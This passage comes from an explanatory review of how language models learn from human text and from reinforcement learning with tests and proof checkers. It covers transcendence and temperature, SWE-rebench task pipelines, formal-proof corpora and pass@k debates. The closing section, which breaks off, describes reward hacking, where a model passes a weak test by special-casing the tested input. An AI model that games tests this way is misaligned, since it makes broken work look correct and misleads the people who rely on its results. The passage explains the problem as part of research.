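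The effect on other skills was small. After fine-tuning on reasoning examples instead, the copies trained on reconstructed writing scored between 80.6% and 84.4% on a 500-problem version of MATH, compared with 83.2% without the extra training. The researchers left the plain-paper copy out of this comparison. They acknowledge that the reconstructed process is only plausible and that nobody knows what the papers' writers were thinking. A model trained on it learns to organise an argument whose result is already known, which is useful for writing up research but may not help much with doing it.

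### When expert text teaches a model

Training on raw papers helps most clearly when the task involves papers. In *LitBench* (2026), researchers trained a model on the full text of papers before fine-tuning it for work with scientific literature. This first step improved its scores, but they judged the gain too small to justify the extra training. The ByteDance experiment gave mixed results for reading. Training on raw papers raised accuracy from 37.9% to 43.1% on questions about documents of up to 32,000 tokens, but lowered the score from 39.8 to 35.9 on questions about language-processing papers. Both test sets were small.

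Learning to predict scientific papers does not by itself enable a model to solve problems. On unseen scientific text, Gupta's small model predicted the next token about as well as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. This shows that it had learned the notation and style of papers, but Gupta did not test whether it could solve problems.

Text that works through problems seems to be the most useful for teaching problem-solving. In *daVinci-LLM*, Qin and colleagues, largely the same team as in *Data Darwinism*, later used Qwen3-235B to clean up mathematical web pages and put their steps in order. With the amount of training held constant, the rewritten pages raised the score on MATH from 38% to 45%, but raised the average across all 19 tests by only 0.56 points. Rewriting therefore improved competition mathematics far more when the source was mathematical web pages than when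 it was papers from many fields.

In the same experiments, questions paired with answers had a large effect. When these pairs made up 30% of the last part of training, the model averaged 40.6 on science and mathematics after 419 billion tokens, compared with 45.8 when they made up 70%. Many of the tests consist of similar questions, so some of the gain may come from practice with the format. The same objection applies to DeepSeek's comparison of papers with web pages, because many of the web pages contain school problems and their solutions.

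Broad explanatory text is also hard to replace. In *MobileLLM-R1*, Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2025) removed one source at a time, including arXiv, from the training data of small models and measured the loss on selected examples of code, mathematics and general knowledge. Removing FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, raised the loss most in all three areas. But the team chose those examples partly with FineWeb-Edu's classifier, which gave that corpus an advantage.

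Expert text is therefore most likely to improve a model when it supplies knowledge the model lacks, as the medical papers probably did, or when the task resembles the text. It helps much less with problem-solving when it leaves out steps a solver needs, though rewriting can restore some of them. A more capable model might fill in those steps itself and learn more from raw papers. The controlled comparisons of raw and rewritten papers used models of at most 7 billion parameters, so they don't rule this out.

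## Whether a model can outperform the people whose text it learned from

People wrote most of the programs, papers and web pages that models learn from, and even synthetic data usually starts from something a person wrote. There are several ways a model can still outperform these people, and how well they work depends on the kind of text. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a newsletter article, rejects what it calls a common argument, that a model trained on human text can at best match its most capable author. The argument is correct for a model that copies its sources exactly, provided that each source is equally likely to have answered every question.

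### The case for a limit

Training rewards a model for matching the probabilities in its training text, whether the text is right or wrong. Suppose a fifth of programmers forget to check that a list isn't empty before using its first item. A model that has learned their habits perfectly will leave out the check a fifth of the time, because always including it would raise the model's loss.

The other part of the argument is about knowledge. If nobody recorded why an experiment failed, a model can't read the reason anywhere, and next-token training doesn't favour the true explanation over a plausible false one. This matters most in research, which aims to find out something that isn't in any document.

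*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) surveys methods for training programs to copy an expert's decisions. According to the survey, the aim is usually not to surpass the expert, but a trained program can often handle much larger problems than the expert could in practice because it has learned a general rule for choosing actions.

### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, disputed the argument for a limit in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), pointing out that an author often has information or time that a predictor lacks. Suppose a web page lists the number 8,633 followed by its prime factors, 89 and 97. The author could pick the two primes first and multiply them, but a model reading from left to right has to factor 8,633 to predict the factors. With very large primes, multiplying is still easy, but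 factoring the product becomes practically impossible.

Yudkowsky uses the factoring example only to show that predicting text can take more skill than writing it, and he doesn't expect models to learn to factor large numbers. The results section of a scientific paper is a more realistic case. The scientists ran the experiment and wrote down what happened, while a model that has read only the methods has to work out what probably happened.

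*AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) gives the example of a geometry proof with a missing symbol. A mathematician can guess from the sentence that the symbol stands for a point. Someone who also reads the previous page and understands the geometry can be almost certain which point it is.

Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to mistakes. Predicting which mistake a person will make can take more skill than that person has, much as an actress can be more intelligent than the character she plays.

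In the comments on *GPTs are predictors not imitators*, one critic objected that the difficulty of predicting text can't be compared with that of "being an actual human", because brains also predict their sensory input and that task has no upper limit either. Yudkowsky replied that he only meant to answer the claim that imitation can't make a model more capable than its sources. Another critic saw no reason to think a model of realistic size, trained on a realistic amount of data, would ever predict that well. This objection is fair because a training task can reward an ability that the model never acquires.

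A third commenter presented the AI researcher Yann LeCun's argument that one mistake by a model can lead to more, because each token it generates becomes part of its input. For example, a model commenting on a chess game might wrongly write that the queen was captured, then continue as if that were true. Others answered that people also make such mistakes and correct them. Current models are much better at correcting their mistakes than those of 2023, partly because developers also train them by trial and error.

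Even a model that predicts text very well might not give better answers than the people who wrote its training data. When asked to continue a careless programmer's file, it should write careless code, because that is the most accurate prediction. To benefit from the model's greater skill, people need to use it in a way that doesn't reproduce the programmer's mistakes.

### Predicting the results of neuroscience experiments

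Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, tested whether models and experts could tell real results from altered ones. They took 200 abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023 and made a second version of each with a substantially different result. Experts tried to pick the original. The team counted the version with lower perplexity, meaning the text the model predicted better, as the model's choice, so the model didn't have to write anything.

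The 15 models averaged 81.4%, compared with 63.4% for 171 neuroscience experts. Guessing would give 50%. Counting only answers from the fifth of experts who rated themselves most knowledgeable about each item raised the human score to 66.2%.

The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences containing the result, so they must also have used the background and methods. The team found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts. Abstracts that were hard for one model tended to be hard for the others, with an average correlation of 0.75, but the correlation in difficulty between a model and the experts was only 0.15.

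A follow-up, *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, used 100 abstracts that GPT-4 had altered, for instance by changing "decreases" to "increases". The gap between the models and the people was smaller, but the models were still clearly ahead.

This is good evidence that models trained on a field's literature can predict some of its findings better than people who work in the field. However, the test involved choosing between two results, which is easier than proposing one, and the correct answer was whichever result the journal had published. Since journals favour some kinds of result, a model could score well partly by learning what gets published.

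### Transcendence and the role of temperature

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when a model trained only to imitate can beat all of its sources. They call this transcendence and define it as

*R*(model) > max *R*(*f*ᵢ),

where *f*ᵢ is one of *k* sources and *R* is the average score on a test. In their setting, a randomly chosen source answers each question in the training data. A model with unlimited data and no limit on what it can learn ends up with the average of the sources' probabilities:

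*f*(answer | question) = (1/*k*) Σ *f*ᵢ(answer | question)

In this setting, a model that simply imitates its sources can't outperform the best of them, because its score is the average of theirs. That average is an even lower limit than the usual argument suggests.

But developers can adjust these probabilities with temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/*τ*, where *τ* is the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. As the temperature approaches zero, the model almost always picks the most probable answer, which amounts to a majority vote among the sources.

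Suppose every source finds the right chess move 40% of the time. Their mistakes might be independent and spread evenly over four wrong moves, or the sources might share a misconception that favours one wrong move.

| | Independent mistakes | Shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Right move in the training data | 40% | 40% |
| Wrong moves in the training data | 15% each for four moves | 45% for one, 5% each for three |
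| Right move at temperature 1 | 40% | 40% |
| Right move at temperature 0.5 | 64% | 43% |
| Right move near temperature 0 | 100% | 0% |

A temperature of 0.5 squares each move's probability, then rescales the results to sum to 1. With independent mistakes, the right move starts at 0.4 and four wrong moves at 0.15 each, so the right move's share becomes 0.4²/(0.4² + 4 × 0.15²) = 0.16/0.25, or 64%. With a shared mistake at 0.45 and three rare ones at 0.05 each, the right move's share is 0.16/(0.16 + 0.2025 + 0.0075), or about 43%. Lowering the temperature helps a little at first because it suppresses the three rare mistakes, but as the temperature approaches zero, the model makes the shared mistake almost every time.

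Zhang and colleagues write the temperature formula differently, which would change the figures for a temperature of 0.5 but not the result near zero. They prove that low enough temperatures produce transcendence if and only if always choosing the most probable answer beats the best source.

A single source that knows the right answer but sometimes answers at random meets this condition, and so can a group of specialists. For example, suppose two players choose among five moves in every position. One always finds the right move in openings and guesses in endgames, and the other does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both, each player is right 60% of the time. Averaging the two players gives the right move a probability of 60% in every position and each wrong move 10%, so a model that learns this average is always right at a temperature near zero.

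The proof assumes that all sources answer the same range of questions and that the training data covers every question in the test. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the theory would have to drop the second assumption to cover reasoning about new situations.

### The chess experiment

To test the theory, the team trained models with 50 million parameters on games from the chess site Lichess, limiting each model to games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training text contained the moves and outcome of each game, but no ratings, rules or pictures of the board. The team then estimated each model's rating from 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program.

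At a temperature of 0.001, the model trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and the one trained on games by players rated up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The first model was therefore about 500 points above the strongest players it had learned from, and could expect to score more than 90% against them.

Lowering the first model's temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of its moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. Its estimated chance of winning rose by only 2.15 percentage points on average, with much larger gains in a few positions. This fits the theory, because weak players often play reasonably until they blunder at a crucial moment, and different players make different mistakes.

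The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of 1500-rated and 2000-rated players. They found that in common positions, players' moves varied most in the 1000 dataset, less in the 1300 dataset, and least in the 1500 dataset.

Lack of diversity is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is limited. The measure leaves out most of the middle of the game, where positions rarely repeat. It also can't distinguish players who share a mistake from players who agree on a good move. The other two models also stopped near 1500, which may be about as well as such a small model can play when it isn't given the board position. Training a larger model on the same games would help separate these explanations.

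Zhang and colleagues stress that removing errors is not evidence that a model can devise solutions that human experts could not. Each move their best model chose was one that a player in the data could have made when playing well.

### Removing noise, choosing specialists and combining knowledge

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe three ways a model can outperform its sources. They tested each with simulated experts who wrote about invented people, places and things, so the model couldn't know any of the facts beforehand.

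The first, skill denoising, is the majority vote described above. Abreu and colleagues set up 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts and made random errors about the rest. A model trained on the experts' writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of 0, but only about 20% at 1.

Skill selection means following the source who knows the subject. It can work even when most people share a misconception, provided that experts write more than others about their own field. For two sources, *a* and *b*, the necessary condition is that the average of

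(*r*ₐ − *r*_b)(*g*ₐ − *g*_b)

is positive. Here *r* is a source's expected score on a question and *g* is the probability that an answer to that question in the training data came from that source.

Suppose a lawyer gets 90% of legal questions and 10% of programming questions right, and a programmer does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 50%. If each writes 80% of the training text in their own field, a model that simply imitates this text scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%, which beats both people without any change in temperature. If they instead write equally often about both subjects, the model scores 50%.

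In the experiment on selection, each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts. With enough experts, the model came close to perfect accuracy. It did better when the experts kept more closely to subjects they knew.

Skill generalization means answering a question that no single source could answer. For example, one expert might know who wrote a book and another where that writer was born, but naming the birthplace of the book's author requires both facts. Abreu and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on the separate facts and on 80,000 examples that combined facts known to the same expert. The model then answered 34% of questions that combined facts from different experts, compared with a baseline of 20%. More varied wording raised this to 37%, and letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it to over 60%.

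Combining facts was much harder than voting or choosing a specialist. Writing out the intermediate step helped because it split one hard question into two, each of which some expert could answer. The taxonomy doesn't cover skill discovery, in which a model acquires a skill that none of its sources had.

### Independent and shared errors in web text, code and papers

Web text has the widest range of specialists, which helps with selection. People on programming forums, for example, usually choose to answer questions they know something about. But as Abreu and colleagues note, people outside a field often share misconceptions about it, and they copy them from one another. Removing near-copies of a page doesn't remove a myth that many pages repeat in different words. On a subject with more enthusiasts than experts, a majority vote may make a model's answers worse.

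Programmers probably make slips such as typing the wrong variable name mostly independently, and the correct form of a common instruction is usually the most frequent one. But a security hole copied into hundreds of projects can appear hundreds of times in the training data, even if someone has since repaired the original. The studies of vulnerable files and renamed copies in The Stack v2 don't show how often programmers working separately make the same mistake, which matters more than the total number of bugs in determining whether the most common version is correct.

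Code and prose also differ from chess in that a correct answer can be written in many ways. Suppose 60% of programmers solve a problem correctly, split evenly among three different programs, while the other 40% all write the same wrong program. Each correct program then comes from only 20% of programmers, so a model sampled at a temperature near zero could produce the wrong one even though most programmers were right. Running the programs and comparing their outputs would avoid this, because the three correct programs would give the same output.

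Random measurement errors in papers from different laboratories are largely independent, so a model that has read many noisy studies can learn a pattern that no single study shows clearly. Publication bias, however, is an error the studies share, so combining them doesn't remove it. A model that imitated the journals' reports of the antidepressant trials would predict success about 94% of the time, when the true rate was 51%. At a temperature near zero, it would predict success every time, which is even further from the true rate.

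### Whether better authors raise the limit

If every author is equally likely to answer every question, replacing weaker authors with better ones always raises the score of a model that simply imitates them, because its score is the average of theirs. If authors specialise, doing so can lower the score. Suppose the lawyer in the example above is replaced by someone who gets 60% of questions right in both fields and writes the same share of the text in each as the lawyer did. The replacement is better on average than the lawyer, but the model's score falls from 74% to 67%.

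At low temperatures, the benefit depends on which mistakes the selection removes. If it removes scattered mistakes that the vote would cancel anyway, the final answers hardly change. In the chess models, for example, raising the cap from 1000 to 1300 made little difference to the best rating.

Removing shared mistakes from the training data can greatly improve accuracy. If a filter removes half of the examples containing the shared mistake in the second case in the table above, the right move makes up 0.4/0.775, or about 52%, of the remaining examples. The accuracy of plain imitation rises by 12 percentage points, while accuracy near a temperature of zero rises from 0% to 100% because the right move is now the most common one.

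Filtering the training text can help a model outperform the people who wrote it only if the filter recognises errors. Most filters for web text select for clarity instead, so they would let through a clearly written misconception. Strict selection can also remove text by the only people who know about an obscure subject, or leave authors so similar that they make the same mistakes. The most useful filter would keep a wide range of authors and remove claims that fail a test.

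### New statements and facts seen only once

Voting and selection can't explain how a model would produce a true statement that none of its sources made. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of this, building on Kalai and Vempala's work on hallucinations, the false statements that models produce. Kalai and Vempala assumed that false statements vastly outnumber true ones and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Under those assumptions, any method of learning would have almost no chance of making a discovery.

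Uzunoglu and colleagues add a frontier, which is the set of claims that the training data makes plausible but doesn't settle. A new material that resembles several known ones might be on the frontier, while a random chemical formula would not. If a fraction *γ* of a model's frontier claims are true on average, and each true one counts as a discovery, the model makes *γ*/(1 − *γ*) discoveries for every false claim.

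How much the model explores depends on monofacts, which are facts that appear exactly once in the training data. A birdwatcher who has seen many species only once should expect more new species, while one who has seen every species dozens of times has probably seen nearly all of them. In the same way, the number of monofacts divided by the number of documents, *μ*, estimates how much remains unseen. If sampling error and errors in the model's probabilities are negligible, the share of its output that consists of discoveries lies between

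*α*(1 − *ρ*)*μ* and *βμ*.

Here *α* and *β* are the lowest and highest probabilities that a frontier claim is true, and *ρ* is the share of the model's new statements that fall outside the frontier. Suppose *μ* is 20%, frontier claims have a 10–30% chance of being true, and half of the model's new statements are on the frontier. Then 1–6% of its output should be discoveries, and for each discovery the model should also make between two and nine false frontier claims.

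To test the theory, the team trained models on datasets with different shares of monofacts, then asked them to produce chemical formulas with specified properties or changes to DNA with specified effects. The correct answers dated from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. A larger share of monofacts led to more discoveries in both fields and in two families of open models, and differences in data diversity didn't explain the increase. The relationship was weaker when repeated training had made the models' probabilities less accurate.

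If this holds more widely, rare facts are valuable, and a filter that keeps only well-established knowledge could make a model more reliable but less inventive. Research papers probably contain more monofacts than ordinary web text, since each paper is supposed to report something new. But the theory doesn't explain how a model learns which claims are plausible. It also counts a true statement as a discovery even if nobody can tell it from the false ones, so an experiment or a proof checker is still needed to separate them.

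### Tests on knowledge a model could not have read

*InquiTree* (2026) tested AI agents on research problems taken from 30 papers. Every model except DeepSeek-R1 did worse on papers published after its training data ended. The researchers concluded that models couldn't yet drive scientific discovery on their own. But the drop mainly shows that models do better on work they have already seen, and the newer problems may have been harder. Uzunoglu and colleagues note that models have since contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous open problem in algebra, so difficulty with new papers does not generally prevent models from making discoveries.

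A stricter test is to train a model only on old text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They showed it and smaller models of the same kind some examples of Python functions, then gave them 100 attempts at each HumanEval problem. The models solved a few problems, and larger models solved slightly more.

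All the correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples. In one case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. To do this, it had to apply the idea of reversing an operation in a language that didn't exist when its training text was written. Its results were still far below those of similar models trained on the modern web, so general reasoning learned from old books did not make up for the lack of training on code.

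Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test, in which a model trained on text up to 1911 would try to discover general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) describes an attempt called Machina Mirabilis and suggests giving models only pre-relativity observations and the requirement that a theory be consistent.

Success would be strong evidence against the claim that models can't go beyond what people have written, as long as the training data contained no later text. Later text is hard to keep out, and talkie learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany despite its filters. Failure would be harder to interpret. Levine and colleagues found that training on old texts scanned with conventional software was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions of the same texts, so a model might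 fail because of bad scans rather than because it was incapable of the discovery.

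## Training against tests and proof checkers

A model trained to imitate text tends to repeat mistakes that are common in that text. Developers can overcome this by having the model attempt tasks and rewarding the attempts that succeed, provided that the attempts are easy to check. This works well for code and formal mathematics because tests and proof checkers can check attempts automatically. Developers can therefore use a repository or a collection of theorems twice, first as text to predict and later as a source of tasks.

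GRPO, a common method of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, has the model attempt each task several times. It compares each attempt's reward *r* with the rewards of the others, then makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely:

score = (*r* − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose two of eight attempts pass and earn 1, while the other six earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success scores +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The same is true if all eight succeed, so the useful tasks are those the model solves some of the time.

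### From a pull request to a training task

*SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at the cloud company Nebius turned public repositories into tasks. For example, a user might report that a date library crashes on 29 February, and a developer might submit a pull request that fixes the bug and adds a test for leap days.

1. The pipeline checks that the project accepted the pull request, that it refers to the bug report, and that it adds or changes tests.
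2. It splits the change into the fix and the tests.
3. An AI agent works out how to install the project and run its tests inside a container, a packaged environment with all the software the project needs.
4. The pipeline runs all the project's tests with the new leap-day test but without the fix, then again with the fix. At least one test must go from failing to passing.
5. Three language models judge whether the bug report is clear enough to work from.
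6. The pipeline repeats the tests three times and drops the task if the results vary.

During training, the model receives the bug report and the old code, but neither the fix nor the new tests. It edits the code, and the developer's software then runs the hidden tests. A typical rule gives a reward of 1 if the leap-day test passes and nothing that worked before has broken, and 0 otherwise.

Very few pull requests get this far:

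| Requirement | Pull requests left |
|---|---|
| None | 29,511,758 |
| Includes tests | 8,593,722 |
| Also refers to an issue | 805,598 |
| Comes from a suitable repository | 583,809 |
| Runs, and the fix makes a failing test pass | 41,349 |
| Has a clear issue | 33,049 |
| Gives the same results three times | 32,079 |

About one in 920 candidates became a task. The final set covers 20 programming languages, and the median fix changes 34 lines in three files. Many of the losses are avoidable, because the agent had only one try at each repository and succeeded with about a fifth of them. In a trial on 103 tasks, the agent's best version succeeded 27% of the time with one try and 63% with ten.

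Badertdinov and colleagues also released more than 120,000 tasks from pull requests that don't refer to an issue. A model wrote the task descriptions. In a check of 509 similar tasks, 23% of the descriptions gave away some detail of the solution.

Other projects have produced more tasks. *SWE-Universe* (2026) started from 33.3 million pull requests and lists 807,693 tasks in one place and 717,122 in another. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes over 100,000, after better tools raised the success rate for building environments from 16.5% to 57.2%. Earlier sets were smaller. According to *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026), SWE-Gym has about 2,400 tasks with environments that people configured by hand, and SWE-smith has 50,000 with bugs that a language model inserted.

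Tasks can also be much larger than a bug fix. *ProgramGym* (2026) has 1,648 tasks in which an agent must rebuild an entire program, with an average of 404 tests for each.

Developers train on only some of the tasks available to them. Reflection AI included SWE-rebench V2 among its candidates for training Beam, then removed tasks that a reference model could solve reliably. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports training on 30,509 tasks from a pool of 2.2 million in 147 environments.

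### From a theorem to a checked proof

In formal mathematics, the task is a statement in a language such as Lean, and the proof checker takes the place of the tests. "The sum of two even integers is even" becomes:

`theorem even_sum (a b : ℤ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) : Even (a + b)`

The model has to supply a proof, which here can be as short as `ha.add hb`, an existing result applied to the two assumptions.

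Mathlib now has over 255,000 proofs written by people, according to *NanoProof* (2026). *OProver* (2026) describes a way to produce many more:

1. Collect formal statements from public datasets. Also find ordinary mathematical statements in Common Crawl and on GitHub, and have a model translate them into Lean.
2. Give the prover a statement and some verified proofs of similar theorems, and have it write a complete proof.
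3. Run Lean. If the proof fails, return the error messages to the prover along with its last attempt, and let it try again, up to a fixed number of rounds.
4. Give each failed proof a reward of 0 and each verified proof 0.8, plus 0.2 if it follows the required format.
5. Add the verified proofs to the corpus, use the successful repairs for fine-tuning, and use theorems that the prover sometimes proves for reinforcement learning. Then repeat.

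The resulting corpus has 1.77 million statements and 6.86 million verified proofs. It also includes failed attempts with their error messages and repairs. But 76% of the statements are at high-school level or below, and only 4.8% are at graduate level. Given 32 attempts per problem, the largest OProver model proved 93.3% of the olympiad-style problems in MiniF2F but only 11.3% of those in PutnamBench, which come from a harder university competition. In 2026, closed systems proved famous open problems.

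A proof checker guarantees that the proof matches the formal statement, but not that the formal statement means what its author intended. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers never goes below zero (3 − 5 equals 0), so a careless translation can turn a hard theorem into a trivial or false one. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) examines MiniF2F and four other popular datasets and concludes that their defects are systematic. Writing reliable statements still takes a lot of expert work. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 statements by hand, reviewed each one and then had an AI system audit them.

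### Mid-training for agents

A model that never succeeds gets no useful reward, so developers first use mid-training so that it can solve more tasks. In October 2026, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues at Nvidia published an unusually complete recipe for this stage in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*. They trained on passages of up to about 256,000 tokens, long enough for an entire small repository. Pull requests with the surrounding code and discussion made up 41% of the data, whole repositories 20%, repeated pretraining data 20%, and recordings of AI agents using tools 10%. The rest was long documents, file histories and logs.

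The team kept only repositories in which enough files import one another (at least a fifth, for most languages), because many public repositories are collections of unrelated scripts. It also removed material from the tests and dropped recordings in which an agent had found the solution online or in the project's history.

A model with 30 billion parameters solved 64.5% of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, after 500 billion tokens of mid-training and a standard round of fine-tuning. Without the mid-training, it solved 60.7%. On a version with more programming languages, mid-training raised the score from 55.8% to 62.8%. A larger model improved from 11.7% to 15.7% on DeepSWE, a set of long tasks written from scratch, but got slightly worse on two other tests.

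The recordings of agents mattered most. In a shorter trial, mid-training only on material written by people raised the SWE-bench Verified score by 0.8 points, and including a small amount of these recordings increased the gain to 3.8 points. Other models produced the recordings, so some of the gain may come from copying a stronger agent. Singhal and colleagues did not test whether spending the same tokens on more pretraining or fine-tuning would have worked as well.

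The reinforcement learning that followed lasted only 20 steps. The mid-trained model kept its lead on SWE-bench Verified, scoring 63.0% compared with 60.4%, but the run was too short to show whether mid-training makes reinforcement learning more effective.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer better evidence on that point in *MidTool*. They mid-trained two small models on 20 billion tokens of documentation, code and synthetic examples of tool use, then gave all the models the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The table shows scores on BFCL, a test of whether a model calls software functions correctly.

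| Model | Mid-training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | No | 39.7% | 39.5% |
| 4 billion parameters | Yes | 50.3% | 54.2% |
| 8 billion parameters | No | 47.6% | 45.8% |
| 8 billion parameters | Yes | 51.1% | 55.1% |

Reinforcement learning improved only the mid-trained models on this test. On a test of customer-service tasks, however, the larger model gained about seven points from reinforcement learning with or without mid-training. Mid-training the smaller model on tool-use data raised its BFCL score after fine-tuning by 10.5 points, while an equal amount of general data raised it by 3.4.

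Mid-training can affect how much a model gains in subjects that reinforcement learning leaves out. In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) mid-trained two versions of Granite-3.3, an 8-billion-parameter model, on about 27 billion tokens, one with worked science problems and one without. Both versions then had reinforcement learning on mathematics and code only. During that stage, scores on graduate-level science questions rose from 29.1% to 52.9% for the version with science problems, and from 19.0% to 35.5% for the version without them.

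The questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and the models started close to that. Some of the gain may come from learning to answer in the right format. But learning the format doesn't explain the final 17-point gap between the two versions. The gap suggests that reinforcement learning drew on knowledge the model already had.

### New ability or more reliable ability

If reinforcement learning mostly draws on what is already there, it may not create new ability at all. Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

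pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model with a 2% chance of success per attempt has a pass@1 of 2% but a pass@100 of about 87%, because the probability that all 100 attempts fail is 0.98^100, or about 13%. A developer with tests or a proof checker can already use this ability by running 100 attempts and keeping one that passes. Without either, the developer doesn't know which attempt to keep.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up as the number of attempts grew, and sometimes overtook them. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly increased how often the model chose solutions it could already produce.

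Training can make a model more reliable but less capable. For example, suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and training raises its success rate to 60% on one but lowers it to zero on the other. Average pass@1 rises from 2% to 30%, while average pass@100 falls from 87% to 50%.

High values of *k* can also overstate a base model's ability. Many of these studies use AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random has a 23% chance of finding the right answer within 256 attempts. Cai and colleagues note that results are more favourable to reinforcement learning in studies that also assess the reasoning.

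The main reply to Yue and colleagues is that ordinary training runs are too short to extend the range of problems a model can solve. *ProRL* (2025) reported that longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning does extend it.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reconciles the two sides with controlled experiments on artificial tasks. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when pretraining had not already covered the tasks heavily and the training problems were just beyond what the model could do reliably. Yue and colleagues' result is consistent with the first condition because they used standard mathematics and coding problems, which pretraining covers well.

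The 2026 evidence also suggests that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the model's earlier training. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on school word problems. When researchers fine-tuned the same model first, reinforcement learning still raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports that mid-training a model on its own varied solutions, without a stronger teacher model, raised its average pass@64 after reinforcement learning from 44.2% to 48.1%.

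Cai and colleagues tested five models on two years of AIME and 500 other competition problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points. They then tried a different method, repeated for three rounds. In each round, they found problems the model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts, fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and resumed reinforcement learning. This raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models. The result supports Yue and colleagues as much as it counters them, because the new solutions came from a teacher, and reinforcement learning made the model produce them reliably.

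Runwal and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can do more by itself. Their Granite model learned to solve programming problems that it had failed in all 16 attempts before training. But a model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail 16 times in a row 72% of the time, so the model may already have been able to solve many of these problems occasionally.

These studies support Yue and colleagues' conclusion for short, ordinary training runs on familiar problems, but not as a general limit. On long tasks, greater reliability can also amount to a new ability. Suppose a task has 200 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish less than once in a billion attempts. At 99% per step, it will finish 13% of the time. The model could already do each step, but it can now finish a task that it would not have finished before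 in any realistic number of attempts. Real agents can correct some of their mistakes, so the effect is less extreme, but it is probably one reason reinforcement learning has been so useful for software agents.

### Whether experience will replace human text

Reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that training on human data is approaching its limits, especially in mathematics, coding and science. They expect future systems to learn mainly from the results of their own actions, with rewards based on what happens in the world rather than on human judgment. One of their examples is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated about 100 million more through reinforcement learning.

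The opposing view is that the base model determines what a model can learn from reinforcement learning. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) proposes that mid-training should supply basic skills, which reinforcement learning then combines and strengthens. It cites a 2025 experiment in which a model stopped improving under reinforcement learning, but kept improving after further pretraining on text rich in particular reasoning habits.

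Models' own attempts now supply more formal proofs than human text does. OProver's corpus contains about 27 times as many proofs as Mathlib, though many are alternative proofs of the same statement. Human text is harder to replace as a source of starting skills and worthwhile tasks. AlphaProof began with human proofs, OProver takes many of its statements from human mathematics, and every task in SWE-rebench V2 started as a change that a project accepted. Models can already create some tasks, such as SWE-smith's inserted bugs, but someone still has to decide which problems are worth solving.

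### Weak tests and rewarded shortcuts

A model learns whatever behaviour is rewarded, even when the reward is mistaken. In software tasks, the most common mistake is a test suite that a wrong solution can pass. If the only leap-day test uses the year 2024, a program that treats 2024 as a special case will pass.

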